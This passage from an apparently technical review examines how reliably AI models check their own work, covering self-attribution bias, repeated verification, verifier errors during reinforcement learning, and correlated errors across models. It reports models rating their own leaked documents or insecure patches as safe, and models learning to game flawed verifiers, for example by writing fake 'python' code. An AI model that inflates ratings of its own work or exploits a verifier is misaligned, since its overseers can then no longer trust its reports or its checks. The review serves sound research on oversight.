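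Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, come closer to a real self-check. Their ten models rated work that, in most of the experiments, they had produced themselves. The main tasks involved writing changes to software, known as *patches*, and taking actions on a computer. The researchers compared three formats:

- **Same turn:** the model produces the work and rates it in one response.
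- **Previous turn:** the work appears in the model's earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Fresh context:** the work appears in a user's message in a new conversation.

The official software tests showed which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues used the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. Here, the AUROC is the chance that a working patch gets a higher rating than a failing one. Phalod used the same score for self-checks.

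The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. This means the ratings ranked a failing patch above a working one in about 1%, 8% and 11% of pairs, respectively. Moving from a fresh context to the other formats raised the ratings of failing patches more than those of working ones, so the ratings became less informative as well as more generous.

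These scores describe one model's ratings, not an average over all ten models. The paper is unclear about which model, since the text names Claude Sonnet 4 but a caption describes GPT-5 rating its own code. A score of 0.99 is much higher than the self-check scores in earlier sections, so these patches may have been unusually easy to sort.

The same tendency appeared in other tasks. Khullar and colleagues planted instructions to write insecure code in software comments, and kept the patches in which the model followed them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the format implied that the model had written it. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 after leaking them itself. The opposite change, from a low score in a fresh context to a high one after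 acting, was five to ten times rarer.

#### Position and authorship together

The bias was strongest when the model had produced the work itself. It often disappeared when the researchers placed another model's patch in the rater's earlier turn, so the format alone doesn't explain the bias. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models deciding whether to change an answer after receiving advice. The models tended to keep their initial answer when they could see it, and the paper attributes this to a drive for consistency with their own choices rather than a preference for any earlier answer.

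This pattern has exceptions. Some computer-use ratings shifted even though the rater had not taken the action. When the format presented essays about ethical dilemmas as the models' own, although the models had not written them, seven of the ten models became more critical on average. The bias is common, but a developer cannot assume that its size or even its direction will be the same on every task.

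Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security of its code, and found no consistent change in the bias. Tsui found that reasoning models have little or no blind spot, but those models could still change their answers, while Khullar and colleagues' models had to rate finished work. Reasoning may help a model recover from a mistake without making its ratings of work it has already submitted less biased.

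### Telling the model who wrote the answer

Moving an answer to a fresh context usually also hides who wrote it. Khullar and colleagues separated these changes by stating in the fresh-context prompt who wrote the answer. A given model's average ratings of an insecure patch typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the patch to that model, attributed it to another model or named no author. Placing the patch in the model's own turn caused much larger shifts.

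*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a clear effect of labels in ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a shared list of 200, and the models then rated one another's selections for qualities such as originality and coherence. The elements were already written, so the models' writing styles could not influence the ratings.

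Without labels, the models showed no overall preference for their own selections after adjustment for quality and each judge's strictness. The researchers then labeled selections of similar quality as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised the average rating by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale compared with the "other" label, and the true author made no significant difference. Most models raised their scores for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as another model's, but Claude Opus 4.7 only did the first and GPT-5.5 only the second.

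The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, while half a point is 5% of the range from 0 to 10. An effect of this size can be statistically clear but still small compared with the effect of position. The tasks also differ, since a patch either passes or fails its tests, while a set of story elements has no correct score. A label may have more influence when the judge has little else to rely on.

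Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals and found a smaller effect. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the score for feasibility by about 0.1. Labels therefore don't always make a model more favourable to its own work. Because neither task has right answers, the study cannot show whether labels make models accept more errors, but leaving the author's name out of a check has no downside.

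### Does a fresh session find more errors in practice?

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a model reviews its own work better in a new session. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. These 30 pieces contained 150 planted errors, five in each. The same model then reviewed each piece, either in the original session or in a new one.

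Song scored the reviews by *precision*, the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, and *recall*, the share of planted errors that the review found. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of the two. The table averages these scores over the usable reviews in each condition:

| What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work alone, in a fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
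| The original conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| The request and the work, in a fresh session | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |

The fresh session beat the original one by only 1.5 points of F1, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). It reported fewer false problems but also found slightly fewer of the planted errors. A second review in the original session scored an F1 of 21.7%, significantly worse than the fresh session.

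In the first version of the paper, Song reported a clear advantage for fresh sessions in all three runs of the experiment. Song withdrew that claim in the updated version because the fresh session had scored highest in only one run, with 37.2% against 25.7% for the original session. In the next run, the fresh session scored 25.0% and the original session scored 28.6%.

Song discarded the third same-session run because 92% of its problem descriptions appeared word for word in the script that created the result files and so might not be genuine model output. Including the run would have made the fresh session's advantage statistically significant (p = 0.043). The remaining same-model records also lack the model's raw output, so nobody can fully verify them.

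A follow-up by the same author, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), describes further problems with the data. The automatic scoring could credit a review for pointing to the right line even if it misidentified the error, and no one checked the matches by hand. Reporting a real fault that Song had not planted counted against the reviewer. The work was in Korean, but 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English. The scoring compared keywords, so it may have undervalued those reviews.

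The main comparison also changes two things at once, because the fresh reviewer saw neither the earlier conversation nor the original request. The condition that restored the request scored lower than the original session, but it also gave the reviewer the role of a sub-agent, which may have affected the result.

Even with perfect records, this experiment would provide little evidence about error coupling. A separate step deliberately inserted the errors, so the model had less reason to believe them than mistakes it had made while trying to get the work right. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias was often weak or absent for work the rater had not produced, so the difference could be small on planted errors but larger on real mistakes.

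### What a fresh context leaves in place

A new conversation helps only if it leaves out the material that could mislead the verifier. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) describes a system in which one step works out what the user has asked for without seeing the assistant's earlier replies. When this step could see those replies, the system's score fell from 80% to 40% on mathematics and from 53% to 11% on code. These figures come from single trials, but they suggest that calling a model an independent reviewer helps little if it can still read the flawed reasoning.

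A wrong draft can also interfere with the next attempt, even after the model has judged it wrong. *Contextual Drag* (2026) examined cases where a model had correctly rejected a draft and then tried to solve the problem with the draft still in view. GPT-OSS-20B did much worse than without a draft, though Nvidia's Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better. Removing a rejected answer before asking for a new one may therefore help.

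These precautions address the effects of the conversation, but they don't remove every link between the verifier and the generator. In the medical audit, Jin and colleagues found the own-error excess even in fresh contexts with the author of each answer hidden, so neither the answer's position nor a label can explain it. Gaps in the model's knowledge are a likelier cause, and a new conversation cannot fill them.

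The audit doesn't show how much larger the excess would have been in the original conversation. Researchers could measure this by having each model judge the same wrong answers, both its own and other models', in a fresh context and in a conversation where the answer appears as the model's earlier turn. Comparing the own-error odds ratios from the two formats would show how much of the coupling a fresh context removes.

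## Does checking again help?

A second check usually removes some of the errors that passed the first, but later checks tend to remove fewer and fewer, because the remaining errors are the ones the verifier is most likely to accept. If the verifier also rejects some right answers, extra checks can lower the share of accepted answers that are right.

The strictest way to repeat a check is to keep an answer only if it passes every time. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) required each proof for the International Mathematical Olympiad to pass five checks. Five passes add little evidence beyond the first if the verifier would make the same mistake each time.

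### What each acceptance adds

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the verifier accepts all the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. If repeated verdicts are independent, Aksu's rule applies at every check, so each acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 1/0.3, or about 3.33. Five acceptances raise the odds from 1:1 to about 412:1, a probability of 99.8%.

In Han's model, each wrong answer instead has its own acceptance probability α. It passes k checks with probability α^k, and the share of all wrong answers that pass is the average, E[α^k]. If a share p of the answers was right to begin with, the share of right answers among those that pass is

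p / (p + (1 − p) · E[α^k]).

Suppose half of the wrong answers have an α of 50% and the other half have an α of 10%. The average is still 30%. But five in six of the wrong answers that pass the first check have an α of 50%, so the second check accepts 43% of the wrong answers that passed the first. After five checks, 1.6% of the wrong answers remain, compared with 0.24% if they all had an α of 30%.

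In a fuller example, Han lets α follow a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and the verdict correlation ρ_v is 1/(a + b + 1). A mean of 30% and a correlation of 0.3 give a = 0.7 and b ≈ 1.63. Han chose the 0.3 for illustration rather than measuring it.

| Number of checks | Remaining errors that the last check accepts | Accepted answers that are right | The same if verdicts were independent |
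|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 51% | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 62% | 91.3% | 97.4% |
| 5 | 74% | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 86% | 98.2% | 99.9994% |

The second column follows from the Beta distribution. A verifier that catches 70% of errors at the first check catches only 26% of the errors that reach the fifth. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted answers are wrong, about 20 times the share a developer would expect if they assumed the checks were independent. After ten checks, the share is about 3,000 times what they would expect.

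The 51% in the second row comes from a formula that holds for any distribution of α. Among errors that pass one check, the next check accepts a share

ᾱ + ρ_v(1 − ᾱ),

which is 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.51. So the verdict correlation measures how far one false acceptance moves the chance of another from its average towards certainty.

If the checks are independent, each additional check leaves 30% of the remaining errors. With the Beta distribution, the errors remaining after k checks eventually shrink in proportion to k^(−b), so each further cut to about a third requires doubling the number of checks.

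### Errors that always pass

In the example so far, enough checks would remove almost every error, because each check has some chance of catching any wrong answer. But repeated checks can't remove errors that the verifier accepts every time. For example, a model that classifies any 14-line poem as a sonnet will approve its own 14-line free verse however many times it checks.

If a share s of the errors always passes, E[α^k] cannot fall below s. The share of accepted answers that are right then has a ceiling of

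p / (p + (1 − p)s).

Repeating a check removes the verifier's chance oversights but not the mistakes it shares with the answer. If half of the answers are right and a fraction s = 10% of the errors always pass, then at most 0.5/0.55, or 91%, of the answers that pass every check are right. Passing any number of checks can multiply the odds that an answer is right by at most 1/s, in this case 10. The limit on a single check that shares a cause of error with the answer has the same form.

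### When more checks make things worse

Real verifiers also reject some right answers. Han extends the example by giving each right answer its own chance of acceptance, averaging 67%. A single check still looks useful because it accepts right answers more than twice as often as wrong ones.

| Check | Remaining right answers accepted | Remaining wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
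|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 30% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 69% | 51% | 75.1% |
| 3 | 71% | 62% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 75% | 74% | 78.7% |
| 10 | 81% | 86% | 75.1% |
| 20 | 87% | 92% | 62.3% |

The fifth check is the last one that helps. The sixth accepts 76% of the remaining right answers and 78% of the remaining wrong ones, and later checks also accept a larger share of wrong answers than right ones. By the twentieth check, reliability is lower than after the first, whereas it would be almost 100% if the checks were independent.

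The long-run effect of repeated checks depends on how many right and wrong answers the verifier almost always accepts. In this example, such answers make up a smaller share of the right answers than of the wrong ones, so enough checks will reject a larger share of the right answers. A developer can't predict this from average acceptance rates, and so can't predict the effect of twenty checks from the error rates of a single check.

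The strict rule also discards most right answers, with only 18% of them surviving five checks in this example. Han seems mistaken in suggesting that a system that can generate new answers avoids the loss of reliability because rejecting right answers then only requires more attempts. The last column gives the share of accepted answers that are right, which is also the accuracy of a system that keeps generating until an answer passes. Such a system always gives the user an answer, but a smaller share of its answers is right after twenty checks than after five.

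### How to estimate the verdict correlation

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 of the generator's own errors and runs the verifier twice on each. If it accepts 30% of them on a single check and 15.3% on both checks, the estimate is

ρ_v = (0.153 − 0.3²) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.30.

If the two verdicts had been independent, the verifier would have accepted only 9% both times. The verifier has to run at a temperature above zero, or the correlation between its verdicts will look close to 1.

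In a simulation with 4,000 wrong answers and a true correlation of 0.30, two verdicts per answer gave an estimate of 0.274, and estimates from three or more were almost exact. Predicting reliability after many checks requires more verdicts per answer. When Han fitted the Beta distribution to eight verdicts per answer, it predicted a reliability of 95.4% after five checks, against a true value of 95.3%.

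The ceiling is much harder to estimate. In Han's simulations, the ceiling is 91% if 10% of errors always pass the check, but 100% if those same errors pass 97% of the time. An error with a 97% chance of passing each check passes five in a row 86% of the time, so five verdicts per answer barely distinguish the two cases. It passes 50 in a row only 22% of the time, so 50 verdicts make the difference clear. A developer who plans to run just a few checks can ignore the distinction, since the two kinds of error behave almost identically over so few checks.

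All of these tests use synthetic data. They show that the estimators recover a correlation Han put into the data, but not that real verdicts follow a Beta distribution or that 0.3 is a typical value. Han says the measurement on real models is still in progress.

### Repeated checks on real answers

Jin and colleagues ran the ordinary self-check nine times on answers from two of their medical datasets and took the majority verdict. It accepted 76% of wrong answers, about the same as a single check on those datasets. They also had the models re-solve each question nine times and accepted an answer if enough of the new answers agreed with it. This method accepted 99.6% of wrong answers. These figures cover the 1,103 of 2,400 cases in which every method compared gave a usable verdict. The test ran at temperature zero, so the nine verdicts were likely to be similar. It rules out a benefit from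 repeating the same call without randomness, but is weak evidence about verdicts sampled at a higher temperature.

Unlike a rule that every check must accept, a majority vote makes the more likely verdict even more likely. Suppose each check independently accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. A majority of nine checks then accepts 99.9% of right answers and 73% of wrong ones. Acceptance becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right, with its likelihood ratio falling from 1.5 to 1.36, even though the verdicts are uncorrelated and the vote rejects fewer right answers.

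In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives the general condition under which voting lowers the share of accepted answers that are right. With many candidates to choose from, this happens if voting raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than for right answers. Verdicts from real language-model judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

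Iyengar also reports that a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges, and presents this as a sign that asking again repeats the mistake. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if eight independent judges each accepted 60% of wrong answers, 32% of those answers would still be accepted by six or more. The figure can't show whether the judges' errors are correlated unless it is compared with how often the judges accept wrong answers on average.

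Results on Olympiad proofs are more favourable. Huang and Yang's system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. In an earlier test, each model wrote 32 solutions and chose its best, and the scores were between 21% and 38%. Huang and Yang expect a few more runs to catch a serious error that the verifier misses once, which amounts to assuming that few errors have an α close to 1. But they did not measure the verifier's error rates, and their system also used the verifier's objections to revise the proofs, so we can't tell from the results how much the five final checks contributed.

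Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They trained one model both to write proofs and to find faults in them. On the hardest problems, the model revised a pool of proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 of its checks. Mathematicians then graded the best proofs and found that the model had fully solved five of six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. The proofs of the fully solved problems had passed every check. On the other problems, the model usually identified the real faults in its own work.

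Such a strict rule needs a verifier that almost never rejects a correct proof. If each check accepted a correct proof 99% of the time, the proof would pass all 64 checks only about half the time. The generator also needed training in self-assessment. Shao and colleagues found that without it, the generator tended to call its proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found the flaws. Errors that passed every check were not a serious obstacle in their tests, which covered a few dozen competition problems.

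### Repeated errors and favoured errors

Either the verdict correlation or the own-error odds ratio can be high while the other is low. If several models always accept the same 30% of wrong answers and always reject the rest, each has a verdict correlation of 1, the highest possible, but an own-error odds ratio of 1, which means no bias toward its own errors.

Suppose a model accepts each of its own errors with a probability of 70% and each comparable error from another model with a probability of 30%, and its repeated verdicts are independent. Its own-error odds ratio is 5.4, within the range that Jin and colleagues measured, and its verdict correlation is 0. Only 3% of its own errors would pass all ten of ten checks, even though the model accepts them more often than another model's errors on any single check.

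Repeating the self-check helps when a model favours its own errors, but not when several models all accept the same errors. Using another of those models as the checker would not help either. The own-error odds ratios in the medical audit therefore don't show whether repeating the self-check would be worthwhile.

### When the verdict becomes feedback

Many systems revise an answer based on the verdict of a check, then check the new version. Each round is another chance to detect a mistake, but also to approve a wrong answer.

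Jin and colleagues tested this with a five-round loop, using 200 questions from each of five datasets for each of their six models. The loop started from the model's frozen answer. In each round, the same model judged the current answer in a fresh context. The next prompt contained the question, the previous answer, the verifier's verdict and explanation, and a request to look at the image again.

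Depending on the dataset, the loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the answers that were wrong at the start, while 66.9% to 96.0% of them were still wrong at the end and had the verifier's approval. Average accuracy fell from 41.20% to 38.58%. With a redesigned check in the same loop, it stayed nearly the same, at 41.27%.

By the end, 88% of the initially wrong cases had received at least one false acceptance. This percentage is cumulative and cannot fall as rounds go by, so it doesn't by itself show that the verifier became more lenient. A verifier whose leniency never changed would also accept more errors at least once in five rounds than in one.

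False acceptance explains why accuracy didn't improve, but not why it fell, since approving a wrong answer doesn't change the number of right answers. The published figures imply that between 8% and 15% of the initially right answers ended up wrong. Two likely causes are false rejections and the prompt's instruction to give a "corrected answer" whatever the verdict.

Results for individual models fit this account. In a separate run on all 696 questions from two of the datasets, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell by 17.2 percentage points, the most of any model, while HuatuoGPT-Vision's changed by only 0.3 points. In the main audit, Qwen3-VL rejected 30% of right answers and HuatuoGPT-Vision only 3%. A verifier that approves nearly everything rarely prompts the model to change a right answer. Jin and colleagues describe this run as a limited stress test, not as evidence that every feedback loop does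 harm.

### When the verdict trains the model

In reinforcement learning, a verifier's mistakes can change the model. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question. A verifier scores them, and training favours the answers that scored above the group's average. Averaging should reduce the effect of the verifier's mistakes if its mistakes on different answers in the group are independent of each other.

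Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics questions, all written by a small Qwen2.5 model. The verifiers were fixed rules that compared each answer with a reference, so this was not self-verification. The estimated correlation between errors in the same group was 0.530, with a 95% interval of 0.500 to 0.560. Eight answers with this correlation carry as much information about the verifier's errors as

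8 / (1 + 7 × 0.530) = 1.70

independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units and 0.69 for answers with square roots, which suggests that the form of the answer matters. If a rule cannot read one way of writing a square root, it will misjudge every answer in the group that uses it.

This correlation is between verdicts on different answers to one question, whereas ρ_v is between repeated verdicts on a single answer. It also reflects both the verifier's faults and the difficulty of the questions, as Xin acknowledges. People labelled 5,556 of the 199,984 answers, but the estimate uses the rules' verdicts instead of those labels, so some of the clustering may come from questions that the model got wrong eight times.

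The consequences for training are uncertain. In about 65% of the groups, all eight answers received the same score, which would give a model nothing to learn from. If every answer had the same chance of a good score, this would happen in about 9% of groups. Very easy and very hard questions would also produce such groups, even with a perfect verifier. Switching between the four sets of rules changed whether an answer scored above or below average in at most 0.83% of groups. Xin did not train a model on any of these scores.

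In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on long sums with decimals. They started with a perfect verifier and added errors they had designed. Random errors slowed learning but hardly affected the final accuracy. Consistent false rejections had a similar effect. When the verifier rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to reply in Chinese and kept improving.

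Training suffered lasting damage when the verifier consistently accepted certain kinds of wrong answers. In one experiment, it accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. The false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and learning stalled because almost every answer earned the reward. In another, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write imitation code with an invented output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

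The verifier's initial error rate did not predict how well training went. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, either above or below, it made fewer false acceptances at the start than when it accepted them on both sides, yet training went worse. Egashira and colleagues used artificial errors that are easier to exploit than most real ones, but the risk for self-verification is still clear. Training that rewards the errors a model's check always accepts can make them more common, whereas using the check only as a filter leaves them a fixed share of the model's mistakes.

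Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had GPT-4o-mini check a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to grade-school mathematics questions. They replaced each rejected answer with one from a stronger model and trained the Qwen model on the replacements. The training data therefore did not include the errors that the verifier had accepted. A developer who relies on the verifier to monitor training may not notice these errors.

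In every round, the verifier judged about 3% of the answers that reached users to be wrong. The true error rate varied between 14% and 32%, while a copy of the system without training stayed near 13%. Rajput and colleagues attribute the decline to training on the replacement answers. The false acceptances did not cause it, but they hid it. The experiment was a single run with a different model as the verifier. The researchers could detect the gap between 3% and at least 14% only because they had reference answers that the verifier was not given.

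## Is a different model a more independent checker?

A different model is usually a more independent checker, but the benefit is smaller than it may seem. Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, and a second model helps mainly when it is good at the task.

### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced the same question with *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter accepts the majority output. If three programs each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, two or more fail on only about 0.03% of inputs. If they all fail on the same 1%, voting doesn't reduce the failure rate.

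Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they stressed that they had examined only the statistical independence of failures. Correlated failures reduce the benefit of voting among versions but don't necessarily eliminate it.

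Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They tried 69 combinations of five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of these produced a program that passed the entry test. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two of these programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

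Voting lowered the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one program failed 10,469 times, and the single-program average without it was 173. About a third of the groups still failed, on an average of 416 inputs each, and no group failed on more than 419. Voting therefore worked well against the one very bad program but did little when two programs in a group contained the same mistake.

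Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues studied a wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. If two solutions fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, they should share F₁F₂/T failures on average. For example, two solutions that each fail four of ten tests should share 1.6. In 66% of pairs, the overlap was significantly larger than this.

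The researchers then calculated how much voting would improve reliability if failures were independent, and what share of that improvement it actually achieved:

| Solutions in the vote | All combinations | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 27% | 44% |
| 5 | 44% | 24% | 44% |

Varying the model helped far more than varying the prompt, but voting achieved less than half of the possible gain. The average chance of passing every test rose from 88% for one solution to 91% for five. The best pair of models reached 97% in groups of three, but GPT-OSS alone reached 98%.

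These calculations assume that all tests are equally hard. If some tests are harder for every program, failures will overlap even when the models have nothing else in common. Part of the overlap may therefore come from the tests rather than from similarities between the models, but it reduces reliability by the same amount either way.

Different failures can also have the same cause. On one problem, 34 partly correct solutions showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most used the same kind of faulty shortcut. They relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's values were arranged.

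### When models choose the same wrong answer

The code studies measure mistakes in writing answers, not in checking them. Mistakes of the first kind can lead to the second because a verifier often solves the problem itself and compares its answer with the one it is checking. If it makes the same mistake, it accepts the wrong answer.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

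For a verifier that accepts an answer only if it matches its own, the false acceptance rate is

P(verifier is also wrong) × P(same wrong answer, given that both are wrong),

where both probabilities refer to questions that the generator got wrong. If the verifier also gets half of those questions wrong, a 60% match rate gives a false acceptance rate of 30%. With random choices it would be about 17%.

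Choosing a model from another company reduces the match rate only slightly. After adjustment for accuracy and other features, models from the same company had a match rate 2.2 percentage points higher on the first leaderboard and 6.6 points higher on the second. Models with the same base architecture had a match rate 7.6 points higher on the second leaderboard, the only one with architecture data.

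More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Similar training could explain this, but so could the questions. The few questions that two strong models both miss may have an especially tempting wrong option. Some may have a mistake in the answer key, in which case both models are right.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This made weaker models look more accurate than they were, because the judge marked wrong answers correct when they matched its own. It made stronger models look less accurate than they were, because the judge marked correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

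### How much does another model's check add?

Lu and colleagues measured more directly how much checking helps. They tested 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, common sense and specialist knowledge. Each verifier reasoned through a proposed answer before judging it correct or incorrect. The main measure was verifier gain, the long-run improvement in accuracy from using only answers the verifier accepts.

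To test whether predicted gains match real improvements, Lu and colleagues had 12 models check each other's answers and their own, in all 144 pairings. The match was closer when the generator had up to ten attempts than when it had three.

The main comparison used 21 models from four families, which had all received further training after learning to predict text. The paper shows the average gains in charts without stating the numbers, but their order is clear:

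| Who checks the answer | Verifier gain | False acceptance rate for verifiers that are better at solving |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | Smallest | Higher |
| Another model in the same family | Slightly larger | Higher |
| A model from a different family | Largest | Slightly lower |

For the newer reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, self-checks added almost nothing. The older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gained more from checking themselves.

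#### Why stronger solvers accept more of their own errors

One reason may be that strong models have already checked their answers while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of answers from the older families. If those checks worked at all, a separate self-check is a repeated check, which tends to catch fewer errors than the first. However, the phrases show only that the model reconsidered its work, not that it found any mistakes.

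Lu and colleagues also suggest that models favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. They found that Qwen models accepted more of their own wrong answers after training in reasoning, and became more useful for checking answers from other model families.

A third reason is that stronger models make more convincing mistakes, which are also hard for other verifiers to catch. This would raise a strong model's false acceptance rate on its own answers even without a bias toward them.

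#### What the averages leave unclear

Verifier gain also depends on how much room the generator has to improve. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them:

| Generator's accuracy | Accuracy of accepted answers | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.0% | 25.0 points |
| 95% | 98.3% | 3.3 points |

When a strong model checks its own answers, they always come from a strong generator, while many of the answers it checks from other families come from weak ones. Its gain will therefore be larger on other families, even if it is equally likely to catch a mistake whichever model made it.

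The false acceptance rate depends on how convincing the generator's mistakes are, though it does not depend on the generator's accuracy in this way. Lu and colleagues compare averages, but they collected results for every pairing of generator and verifier, so a regression could separate these effects from a real advantage of using another model.

Some of the model families in the study are also related. The DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further, yet the study counts a DeepSeek model checking a Qwen2.5 model as a check across families. If shared origins make errors more similar, the study may understate the benefit of using an unrelated verifier.

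#### Similar solutions, smaller gains

Lu and colleagues measured the similarity between models' solutions directly. They converted each solution into a vector that represents its meaning, then averaged the cosine similarity between two models' solutions to the same problems. In 108 pairings of models from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions were more similar to their own, and the gain from verification was smaller. Within families, verifiers also accepted more wrong answers as similarity rose, but the gains were too small to show a strong trend.

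This supports choosing a verifier that solves problems differently, but it doesn't prove that similarity causes the false acceptances. The similarity measure counts both right and wrong answers, so two strong models may look similar because they both solve most problems correctly. There is then little room for improvement, and the remaining errors are hard to catch.

The task mattered too. Mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles gave larger gains than questions that depended on knowledge, whoever did the checking.

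### Two models that accept the same false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found much less benefit from pairing models from different families. They tested 15 open models (1.7 to 405 billion parameters) from five families on five datasets of true and false claims. The models all judged the same fixed claims and did not check each other's answers.

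A *false agreement* occurs when both models accept the same false claim. Its frequency depends on how often each model accepts false claims and how strongly those errors are correlated. For a randomly chosen false claim, let E₁ be 1 if the first model accepts it and 0 if not, and define E₂ the same way for the second model. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the error rates p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both models accept the claim, so its average is the false-agreement rate, FA.

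The covariance of the two errors is FA − p₁p₂. A variable that is always 0 or 1 has variance p(1 − p), so the correlation is

ρ = (FA − p₁p₂) / (√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))).

Rearranging gives

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected if the errors were independent. The second is the extra overlap due to correlation. Using a less correlated model reduces only the second term, so the total can still rise if that model is less accurate.

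#### Why lower correlation made little difference

To compare model families, Gorbett and colleagues used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. One type, the mass-mean probe, uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims. The other uses logistic regression.

| Probe | Models in the pair | Error correlation | False agreement |
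|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

With both probes, errors were less correlated across families, but false agreement barely changed. With the logistic probe, it was slightly higher across families. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

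An example with realistic numbers shows why the effect is small. Suppose two models each accept 21% of false claims. Lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 10.4% to 8.7%. Lowering both error rates to about 18% has the same effect, even if the correlation stays at 0.36. If the less correlated second model accepts 27% of false claims instead of 21%, the share that both accept returns to 10.4%.

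Part of the result came from the choice of models. Two of the five families had only one model each, and these were less accurate than average, which made pairs across families look worse. Without them, false agreement with the logistic probe was 8.4% both for pairs within a family and for pairs across families. With the mass-mean probe, pairs across families kept an advantage of about one percentage point, but it was no longer statistically significant among models of similar size.

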